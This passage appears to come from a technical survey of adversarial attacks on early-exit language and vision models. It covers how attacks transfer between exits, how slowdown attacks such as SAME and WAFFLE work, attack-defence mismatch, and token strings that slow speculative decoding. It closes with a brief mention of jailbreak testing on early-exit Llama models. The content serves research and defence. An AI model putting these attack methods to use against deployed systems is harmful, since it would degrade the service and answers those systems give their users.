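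The internal classifiers' errors on clean text are far from independent. In Coalson and colleagues' tests on SST-2, PABEE with a patience of 6 used an average of about 7.6 layers per text. Since exits start at layer 7, at most about 12% of texts can have reached layer 12. Under the theorem's assumptions, nearly all of PABEE's errors would come from those texts. The final classifier gets about 7% of texts wrong, so PABEE's total error rate would be below 1%. Zhou and colleagues measured an error rate of 7.0%, only slightly better than the 7.2% for ordinary ALBERT.

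Zhou and colleagues simulated 12 classifiers with equal accuracy and independent errors, running each setting 10,000 times. A patience of about 3 gave the best accuracy in the simulation, but real models did best at about 6. They attribute the difference to real classifiers becoming more accurate with depth. Correlated errors could have the same effect, because a classifier that tends to repeat its neighbour's mistakes adds little evidence by agreeing with it, so a longer run of agreement is needed to justify stopping.

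### When an attack raises the error rate

The theorem concerns ordinary inputs, and an attack changes the error rates that the theorem depends on. If an attack raises q to 0.5, (1/2q)ᵗ equals 1 and the right-hand side of the condition is just p. The left-hand side is at least 1, so the condition fails for every patience value. With 12 layers, a patience of 6 and p still at 0.1, the condition already fails when q reaches about 0.31.

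When the condition fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but PABEE may still help. For example, an attack might make the final classifier wrong on 90% of texts but the internal classifiers wrong on only 50%, so exiting early would avoid some errors. This is possible if later layers are more fragile, as the overthinking argument suggests.

When the classifiers' error rate is above 50%, however, they are more likely to agree on a wrong label than on the right one. If each classifier were wrong 60% of the time and their errors were independent, seven matching labels would be wrong about 17 times as often as right, so about 94% of the texts that exited at layer 7 would get the wrong answer. Even independent classifiers therefore protect a model only while most of them are usually right about the attacked text.

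### Why stacked classifiers should share errors

PABEE's classifiers all take their input from different layers of the same network, whereas the classifiers in an ordinary ensemble often belong to separate networks. A word substitution changes the input to layer 1, and every later layer builds on the result. Transformer layers also add their output to the hidden state they receive, so much of that state carries over from layer to layer.

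Training PABEE's classifiers on the same texts and labels also increases their overlap, as does ALBERT's use of the same weights in every layer. The classifiers still aren't identical, and Kaya and colleagues found that an internal one can be right when the final one is wrong. The useful question is therefore how many errors they share, and the most detailed measurements come from image networks.

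### Early exits with and without adversarial training

In *Triple Wins*, Hu and colleagues combined confidence-based early exits with adversarial training, and their results make it possible to separate the two contributions.

Hu and colleagues used three forms of white-box attack, each allowed to change every pixel by a small amount (about 3% of its range for the colour images in CIFAR-10). A single attack maximises the loss of one chosen exit. An average attack maximises the average loss over all the exits. A max-average attack generates a single attack for each exit and keeps the one that causes the highest average loss. They ran every variant and reported the lowest accuracy as the worst case.

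The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-38, an image network to which they added six early exits.

| Exits | Attack used in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Worst-case accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | none | 92.4 | 0.01 |
| Seven | single attack on the final exit | 83.7 | 5.6 |
| Seven | average attack | 82.4 | 40.5 |
| Seven | max-average attack | 83.8 | 43.3 |
| One | standard attack on the only exit | 83.6 | 42.3 |

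Adversarial training accounts for almost all of the robustness. The network with seven exits misclassified practically every attacked image without it. When adversarial training was used, the early exits added about one percentage point over the single-exit network. The gain was 0.07 points for MobileNetV2 and 0.12 points for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Differences this small could be due to chance. The early exits more clearly reduced computation, by 27% to 34%, with no loss of robustness.

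PABEE has no adversarial training, so the first row is the comparable one. The attack was white-box and the exit rule considered one classifier at a time, so this result doesn't refute PABEE's result against TextFooler. But it doesn't support the idea that adding exits makes a model robust.

The second row shows that exits can have different weaknesses even though they share layers. After training on attacks against the final exit only, the network classified 42.7% of images correctly under a single attack on that exit, but only 5.6% under an attack on the second exit.

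### How far an attack on one exit spreads

In *NEO-KD*, Ham, Park and colleagues (2023) directly measured how often exits fail together. They trained an image network with seven exits on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and selected test images that every exit classified correctly. They then crafted attacks on one exit at a time and counted how often each attack fooled the other exits.

With ordinary adversarial training, an attack fooled the exit it targeted 73% to 82% of the time and the other exits 24% of the time on average. This suggests that the exits shared some of their weaknesses, but far from all. The rate for the other exits would be close to zero if they shared none, and would match the rate for the targeted exit if they shared all of them.

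An attack on one exit tended to fool neighbouring exits more often than distant ones. Attacks on exit 6 fooled exit 7 in 42% of cases and exit 1 in 20%, while attacks on exit 1 fooled exit 7 in 13%. This is bad for patience-based exit, which requires consecutive classifiers to agree. Requiring distant classifiers to agree might rely on more independent evidence, although the earliest layers are less accurate.

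NEO-KD is a training method meant to make the exits differ. It uses distillation, which trains one prediction to imitate another. Neighbour distillation trains each exit's prediction on an attacked image to match the average prediction of that exit and its neighbours on the clean image. Orthogonal distillation discourages the exits from making the same mistake by giving each one a different random set of wrong labels. An exit's training target keeps the probabilities of the correct label and the labels in its set, and sets the rest to zero. With three exits and four labels, for instance, each exit's target would include the correct label and a different wrong label.

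The table compares this with two other methods. The success rates on the targeted exit are averages over the seven exits.

| Training method | Success on the targeted exit (%) | Success on other exits (%) | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 77 | 23.7 | 31% |
| Every exit also imitates the last one | 75 | 33.4 | 45% |
| NEO-KD | 61 | 20.1 | 33% |

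Making every exit imitate the last one clearly increased the spread of attacks between exits. NEO-KD reduced this spread, but it reduced the success of direct attacks even more, so the proportion of successful attacks that spread did not fall. NEO-KD seems to have made each exit harder to fool without making the exits fail more independently.

Ham and colleagues' accuracy results also suggest that forcing exits to differ is not enough for robustness. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy across three exits under the average attack was 40.0% with ordinary adversarial training and 44.2% with NEO-KD. Orthogonal distillation alone gave 39.0%, slightly worse than leaving it out. Orthogonal distillation resembles Pang and colleagues' diversity method for ensembles, which Tramèr and colleagues broke.

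Orthogonal distillation would also be hard to apply to PABEE. It divides the wrong labels equally among the exits, so it needs at least as many wrong labels as exits. A 12-layer PABEE model has 12 classifiers, but each text has only one wrong label in a sentiment task and two in MNLI. With two labels, any two classifiers that are wrong about a text must predict the same label.

### Attacking the wrong exit

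If attacks transfer only partly between exits, a test that attacks the wrong exit will make a model look more robust than it is. *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this attack-defence mismatch and demonstrates it with a version of ResNet-18 that has four exits but always answers at the third. The table uses figures from the paper's supplement to show this model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

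| Exit attacked | Accuracy at exit 3 (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2 |
| 2 | 74.3 |
| 3 | 42.4 |
| 4 | 59.3 |
| Average of all four | 56.5 |

Attacking the classifier that gives the answer is by far the most effective. Attacking all four at once is less effective because part of the effort goes into fooling classifiers that don't affect the answer.

Xu and colleagues propose AIMER, an evaluation method that chooses which exits to attack. It treats the attack as a game in which one player picks a set of exits to attack and the other picks a set of exits to answer with. AIMER estimates the model's accuracy for every pair of choices on a small sample of images. The attacker knows how often the model uses each set of exits and attacks the set that gives the lowest expected accuracy. When the model chooses exits based on confidence, AIMER measures how often it uses each one on attacked images and treats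 those frequencies as the probabilities of a random choice.

The paper's headline result is that AIMER measured robustness "13.52% lower" than earlier methods under AutoAttack. That result comes from the ResNet-18 that always exits at exit 3, where accuracy fell 13.52 percentage points, from 55.92% under the max-average attack to 42.40%. An attacker who targeted exit 3 would have found the same weakness. For the published defences with confidence-based exits in the main comparison, AIMER lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by less than one point compared with the best earlier evaluation. The gap was larger under some other attacks, reaching 4.7 points for one network.

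Earlier evaluations of these defences were therefore somewhat too favourable, but the headline figure overstates the problem for models that choose their exits by confidence. The AutoAttack gap was only 0.3 points for one of the networks, a vision transformer with four exits.

AIMER would be impractical for PABEE because the number of possible sets of exits grows exponentially with the number of exits. Four exits give 15 sets, while 12 give 4,095 sets and almost 17 million pairs of choices. An attacker with access to PABEE also doesn't need AIMER, since the patience formula already shows which classifiers to target.

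### Choosing exits at random

Xu and colleagues also used mismatch as the basis for a defence called NEED. The model answers with a randomly chosen exit or group of exits, so the attacker can't know which one to target. NEED sets the probabilities at a Nash equilibrium of the game between attacker and defender, where neither can do better by changing only their own strategy.

NEED's largest reported gain in robustness over a single-exit network is 5.58 percentage points, from 38.03% to 43.61% under AutoAttack. The table shows the gains over single-exit VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 for four adversarial training methods. EoT-PGD is an attack designed for models that behave randomly.

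| Training method | Gain under AutoAttack (points) | Gain under EoT-PGD (points) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| TRADES | 5.7 | 0.1 |
| MART | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| FAT | 5.6 | 2.8 |

The gains were much smaller under the attack that takes randomness into account. Xu and colleagues suggest that part of AutoAttack works poorly when the choice of exits changes, because its altered images easily fail when a different exit produces the prediction. Some of the 5.58 points may therefore come from a weakness in the attack.

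NEED's results support a limited version of the ensemble claim. Under attacks chosen by AIMER, NEED's random choice between exits kept 2.1 points more accuracy than always using the final exit with ResNet-18, and 3.0 points more with VGG-16. Random choice would not have helped if every exit failed on the same images, so the exits' weaknesses must differ enough for a defender to benefit.

PABEE can't benefit in the same way, because it always gives the same answer to the same text. An attacker with a copy of the model can work out in advance where an altered text will exit. NEED also relies on adversarial training. Without it, a VGG-16 network with NEED kept only 0.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Xu and colleagues consider it an open question whether NEED's benefit from mismatch counts as part of a model's true robustness.

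### Can weak defences add up to a strong one?

PABEE's internal classifiers are individually easy to fool, so the ensemble argument depends on whether several weak defences can make a strong one. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three such combinations in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. Two had components designed to work together, and the third combined three unrelated defences. An adaptive attacker fooled all three with small changes to the input. The researchers concluded that combining weak defences is not enough to make a strong one.

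*ATHENA* (2020) reports more encouraging results from training many classifiers, each on a differently transformed version of the data, and combining their predictions, for example by majority vote. Sets of two or three transformations rarely worked against every kind of attack, but in larger and more varied sets, the classifiers appeared to compensate for one another's weaknesses.

PABEE is closer to the combinations that failed. ATHENA's classifiers vary because they are trained separately and receive different versions of the input, whereas PABEE's are trained together and all receive the same text through the same network. PABEE has as many as 12 classifiers, but the number matters less if adjacent ones make the same errors.

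### Shared errors under TextFooler

Published averages also give a rough measure of shared failure in a language model. When Coalson and colleagues attacked PABEE on SST-2 with TextFooler, the model ran about 8.9 layers per text and got 22% of the texts right. Let f be the share of texts that ran all 12 layers. Every other text ran at least 7, so

$$12f+7(1-f)\le 8.9,\qquad\text{which gives } f\le 0.38$$

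At least 62% of the attacked texts therefore exited early. Even if every correctly labeled text exited early, at least 40% of all the attacked texts exited early with the wrong label. For each of these, seven classifiers in a row gave the same wrong label.

The same calculation for MNLI, with 10.0 layers and 25% accuracy, gives at least 15%. Both figures are approximate because they come from efficacy scores, and they include some texts that the model got wrong before the attack. On SST-2, those texts can account for only a small part of the 40%, since PABEE gets about 93% of clean texts right.

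Zhou and colleagues expected fooling several classifiers at once to be much harder than fooling one, yet TextFooler fooled several on a large share of the SST-2 texts. Evidently, a rewording that fools one classifier often fools several in a row. Requiring agreement may still have prevented errors on some of the other texts, which would fit PABEE's lead over ordinary ALBERT in the 2020 test.

The averages don't measure how many mistakes any two layers share. To find out, a researcher could record all 12 predictions for every attacked text. If the classifiers at layers 6 and 7 were each wrong on 30% of the texts, both would be wrong on 9% if their errors were independent and on 30% if their errors were completely shared. To learn more about the attacker's options, a researcher could repeat Ham and colleagues' experiment on text by crafting rewordings against one internal classifier at a time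 and counting how many of the other 11 each rewording fools.

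## Do the findings carry over to other exit rules and to generative models?

The attacks on patience-based exit described so far all targeted BERT or ALBERT models that choose between two or three labels. Researchers have attacked few of the early-exit models that use a different exit rule or backbone, or that generate text.

### Requiring confidence as well as agreement

PABEE ignores how confident its classifiers are, but PCEE-BERT, a 2022 model, combines patience with confidence. Xu and McAuley describe it as stopping when several consecutive classifiers are confident, and they don't mention any requirement that the classifiers predict the same label.

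Under attack, it matters a lot whether an exit rule requires the labels to match. The table shows three rules applied to a 12-layer model when the correct label is A. Each rule stops after seven qualifying classifiers in a row and returns the latest label. "Confident" means a probability of at least 90%.

| Predictions | Same label (PABEE) | Same label and confident | Confident only |
|---|---|---|---|
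| A at 51% in every layer | A at layer 7 | A at layer 12 | A at layer 12 |
| B at 60% in layers 1–7, then A at 95% | B at layer 7 | A at layer 12 | A at layer 12 |
| A at 95%, except A at 60% in layer 6 and B at 95% in layer 12 | A at layer 7 | B at layer 12 | B at layer 12 |
| A at 95%, except B at 95% in layer 7 | A at layer 12 | A at layer 12 | B at layer 7 |

Adding a confidence test to PABEE's rule blocks a wrong early exit if the classifiers agree on the wrong label with low confidence. It doesn't help if their confidence in the wrong label is high, which happens even without an attacker. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, found that the fourth layer of a BERT-large model gave the wrong label a probability above 70% on about 12% of the texts in QNLI, a two-label task.

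The added test also makes slowdown attacks easier. At the same patience, it can only delay an exit, and an attacker can cause the delay without changing any label. Making the classifier at layer 5, 6 or 7 unsure is enough to send a text to the last layer. An attacker who wants errors then needs only one wrong label, at layer 12, whereas PABEE's rule requires two. Lowering the patience would recover some speed, but fewer wrong labels could then cause a wrong exit.

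If the labels don't have to match, agreement no longer protects the model, and one confident mistake at layer 7 can produce a wrong answer even when the other eleven classifiers are right. A slowdown attack that makes neighbouring classifiers predict different labels, as SAME does, would not delay an exit as long as each classifier stayed confident, but one that pushes their outputs towards uniform would.

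These comparisons follow from the rules alone. Neither SAME nor WAFFLE tested PCEE-BERT, so how often each pattern occurs under attack is unknown.

### Rules that pool predictions

PastFuture, from 2021, combines past predictions with forecasts of later ones instead of counting repeated labels. Xu and McAuley explain that the forecasts come from linear layers called imitation learners, which estimate the hidden states of layers the model has not yet run. The model exits if the entropy of the combined prediction is low enough.

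One classifier that disagrees with the others has less effect on a mixture than on a patience counter. If four classifiers give label A probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.95, their simple average is still 0.74, but PABEE's counter would reset at the third classifier and again at the fourth.

However, the predicted future outputs are not independent evidence, because the imitation learners compute them from the current hidden state. A word change that distorts layer 4 therefore also distorts the predictions for layers 5 to 12. Coalson and colleagues removed most of PastFuture's computational savings with WAFFLE, although PastFuture usually kept more accuracy than PABEE under TextFooler.

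The voting rule in *Early Exiting with Ensemble Internal Classifiers* also avoids resets, because the model stops once one label has enough votes, whether or not they are consecutive. If a 12-layer model with two labels needs seven equally weighted votes, an attacker has to make at least five of the first eleven classifiers disagree with the majority to prevent an early exit, whereas one is enough with PABEE at a patience of 6. How much harder this makes the attack depends on how often neighbouring classifiers change their labels together.

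The training method could matter as much as the exit rule. LeeBERT keeps PABEE's rule but trains the internal classifiers to imitate one another. In Ham and colleagues' image experiments, training every exit to imitate the last one made an attack on one exit more likely to fool the others. LeeBERT's classifiers might therefore agree sooner on clean text but also share more mistakes under attack.

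### Risk control on shifted data

Some exit rules aim to limit the share of wrong answers, known as the risk. UAT, the method in "Beyond Greedy Exits", trains a small extra network to estimate how reliable each classifier's output is. It multiplies this estimate by the classifier's confidence and exits if the product reaches a threshold.

UAT adjusts the threshold as inputs arrive, without the correct labels. It chooses among ten values between 0.5 and 1.0 using a bandit algorithm, which tries different values and increasingly favours those that have produced the highest rewards. The reward is the product of confidence and estimated reliability, minus a penalty for each layer used. Bajpai and Hanawal prove a bound on the risk, but it depends on accurate reliability estimates, which an attacker could try to distort.

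The paper's main robustness experiments use shifted data, not adversarial inputs. In one, Bajpai and Hanawal added random noise to photographs and measured how well a model captioned them. The scores below use CIDEr, which compares a caption with human-written ones. BEEM, another early-exit method, combines several classifiers.

| Method | Score, low noise (0.1) | Score, high noise (1.0) | Speed-up, low noise | Speed-up, high noise |
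|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 142.5 | 128.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| UAT | 139.7 | 125.5 | 1.70 | 1.81 |
| BEEM | 132.0 | 104.5 | 1.60 | 1.82 |

UAT stayed about 3 points behind the full model, while BEEM went from 10.5 points behind to 24.1. Combining classifiers therefore did not protect BEEM from noise. This comparison did not include PABEE.

Noise also made all five early-exit methods in the experiment faster, whereas a slowdown attack makes them slower. Random noise rarely produces the specific changes that an attacker searches for, so good results on noisy images don't show that UAT would withstand an attack on its exit rule. UAT's adjustable threshold might give attackers another target, since someone who sends many inputs could influence the threshold applied to other users' inputs.

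### RoBERTa was harder to slow

The backbone can change the result even when the exit rule stays the same. Chen and colleagues ran SAME on entropy-based exits with BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows speed-ups before and after SAME-Word at the stricter 2% setting.

| Task | BERT | Gain removed | RoBERTa | Gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.40 → 1.10 | 93% | 2.31 → 1.63 | 52% |
| MNLI | 1.40 → 1.01 | 98% | 1.34 → 1.17 | 50% |
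| MRPC | 1.51 → 1.02 | 96% | 1.63 → 1.39 | 38% |
| QQP | 2.68 → 1.25 | 85% | 2.09 → 1.33 | 70% |
| CoLA | 1.36 → 1.02 | 94% | 1.29 → 1.01 | 97% |

Across all eight test sets, SAME-Word removed an average of 58% of RoBERTa's gain, compared with about 90% for BERT. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to RoBERTa's longer pretraining on more text. The exception is CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, where RoBERTa lost almost all of its gain, so its resistance also depends on the task.

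This doesn't establish that RoBERTa would also protect a patience-based model, because Chen and colleagues tested patience-based exit only on BERT and ALBERT. They also found that misspellings were more effective against entropy-based exits and word replacements were more effective against patience-based ones, so resistance under one rule may not carry over to the other.

On clean MNLI text, RoBERTa ran about nine layers on average, yet only 0.7% of texts needed 11 or more. BERT averaged slightly fewer layers, but 28% of its texts needed at least 11. RoBERTa's classifiers seem to become confident at a similar, fairly late depth for most texts. If their predicted labels also settled that late, a patience of 6 would rarely allow an early exit, and an attacker would have little speedup to remove. Patience might work well if the labels settled much earlier.

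Chen and colleagues' accuracy comparison under SAME used only BERT, so it can't show whether RoBERTa's classifiers kept giving the right answers.

### Vision transformers that skip parts of themselves

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2021) reported in *MIA-Former* that vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, became faster and more robust when they adapted the amount of computation to each image. They attribute the robustness to an ensemble-like effect, much as Zhou and colleagues did for PABEE, but MIA-Former has no agreement rule.

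Before each block of layers, a small controller network decides whether to skip the whole block. If it keeps the block, it can still skip individual tokens or attention heads, the parts of a block that compare tokens with one another. Yu and colleagues trained the controller in three stages:

1. They trained it to skip nothing, so that the model behaved like the original.
2. They trained it together with the rest of the model, with a penalty for exceeding a target amount of computation.
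3. They fine-tuned both with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and low computation.

They then attacked the model on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, with two standard gradient-based methods. PGD changes an image in repeated steps, and FGSM changes it in one step. Compared with ordinary DeiT-Small, a widely used vision transformer, MIA-Former kept 2.4 points more accuracy under PGD and 3.0 points more under FGSM. It used 26% less computation and had similar accuracy on clean images.

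DynamicViT, which skips only tokens, was less robust than ordinary DeiT-Small under both attacks, so skipping computation is not enough to produce this gain. MIA-Former's robustness also depended on how it was trained. At the same computation target, its accuracy under attack was 20.2% when the final training stage inherited 75% of the controller's earlier weights and 17.5% when it inherited all of them. That difference is about as large as the reported gain over DeiT-Small.

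Yu and colleagues report no attack aimed at the controller. It rounds its scores to "skip" or "keep", which gives a gradient-based attack little information about how to change that decision. Some of the gain could therefore come from a poorly guided attack, as it could for PABEE under TextFooler. Either way, the gain comes from a learned controller, so it isn't evidence about patience.

### What agreement means when a model writes text

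A generative language model produces one token at a time and normally runs every layer for each one. With early exit, it can stop at a different layer for each token. A patience rule would stop it once several consecutive layers predicted the same next token.

A generative model chooses from a vocabulary that usually contains tens of thousands of tokens, so its classifiers are much less likely to agree by chance. Seven classifiers guessing at random between two labels would all agree 1.6% of the time, but this would almost never happen with 30,000 equally likely tokens.

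Agreement is also easier to disrupt. "Big" and "large" might both suit a sentence, but a switch between them would reset the counter just as an error would. An attacker trying to slow the model could use any token that briefly became the top prediction. A large vocabulary could make it harder to force a wrong early exit, because two wrong classifiers may choose different tokens, which can't happen with only two labels. That difficulty would disappear if the layers shared a bias, such as favouring a common word.

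In a generative model, one altered input token may change the layer at which the first output token exits, and therefore which token the model generates. That token becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Even if each token had a 99% chance of matching the full model's output, independently of the others, a 100-token answer would match completely only 37% of the time.

Early exit can also leave later tokens without some of the hidden states used to process them. Each transformer layer uses earlier tokens' hidden states from the same depth, so if an earlier token stopped at layer 8, layer 9 has no computed state for it. Xu and McAuley describe methods that copy the token's last state to the layers above. These copies differ from what the full model would have computed, so an attacker who changes where a token exits could affect later tokens even if the token itself stayed the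 same.

Slowdown attacks are also a greater threat to generative models. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker could prevent early exits or make the model write a longer answer, but they left generation for future work.

Even without an attacker, patience-based early exit performs less well in generation. Bajpai and Hanawal applied PABEE to T5-large, a text-generating transformer. It was 1.90 times as fast as the full model, but its score for summarising dialogues fell from 48.8 to 42.3, and its translation score fell from 39.2 to 35.8. On BERT-large, PABEE lost at most one point on any task, though it was only 1.53 times as fast. These results give little support in generation to Zhou and colleagues' argument that agreement can improve on the full model's answers.

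*The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) reports that exit patterns depended mainly on the model and only weakly on the task. Larger models tend to suit early exit better, while further training after the initial pretraining tends to make a model less suitable. A robustness result from one generative model might therefore not apply to another.

### Attacks on generative models

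A related attack targets agreement between two models. In speculative decoding, a faster drafter model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them together in one pass. The more proposals the main model accepts, the fewer passes it needs. In *Speedbumps*, Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026) added a string of tokens to input documents to make the two models disagree.

Early disagreement is especially costly because the main model can accept a proposed token only if it has accepted all the tokens before it. If rᵢ is the chance of accepting the i-th token once the earlier ones have passed, the expected number accepted from m proposals is

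$$\mathbb{E}[L]=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{i}r_j$$

With four proposals and an 80% chance at each step, this is about 2.4 tokens. Lowering only the chance at the first step to 40% halves the number to about 1.2.

Jones and colleagues' attacks reduced the speed-up from speculative decoding by 12% to 37%, depending on the task, when the main model always chose its most likely token. In the strongest case, the main model needed 3.2 times as many passes per token. When the main model sampled its tokens at random, some attacks made speculative decoding slower than ordinary decoding.

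Jones and colleagues computed one attack string per task and reused it unchanged on new inputs, whereas SAME searches separately for each text. But in speculative decoding the main model still checks every token, so disagreement with the draft model slows generation without removing a safeguard on the answer. The added string did lower output quality, and preserving that quality removed most of the slowdown.

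In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) tested adversarial prompts on two Llama models with fixed early exits. They found that shallower exits were much more resistant in one model but only slightly more resistant in the other. No published study appears to have tested whether agreement-based exit makes a generative model more robust.
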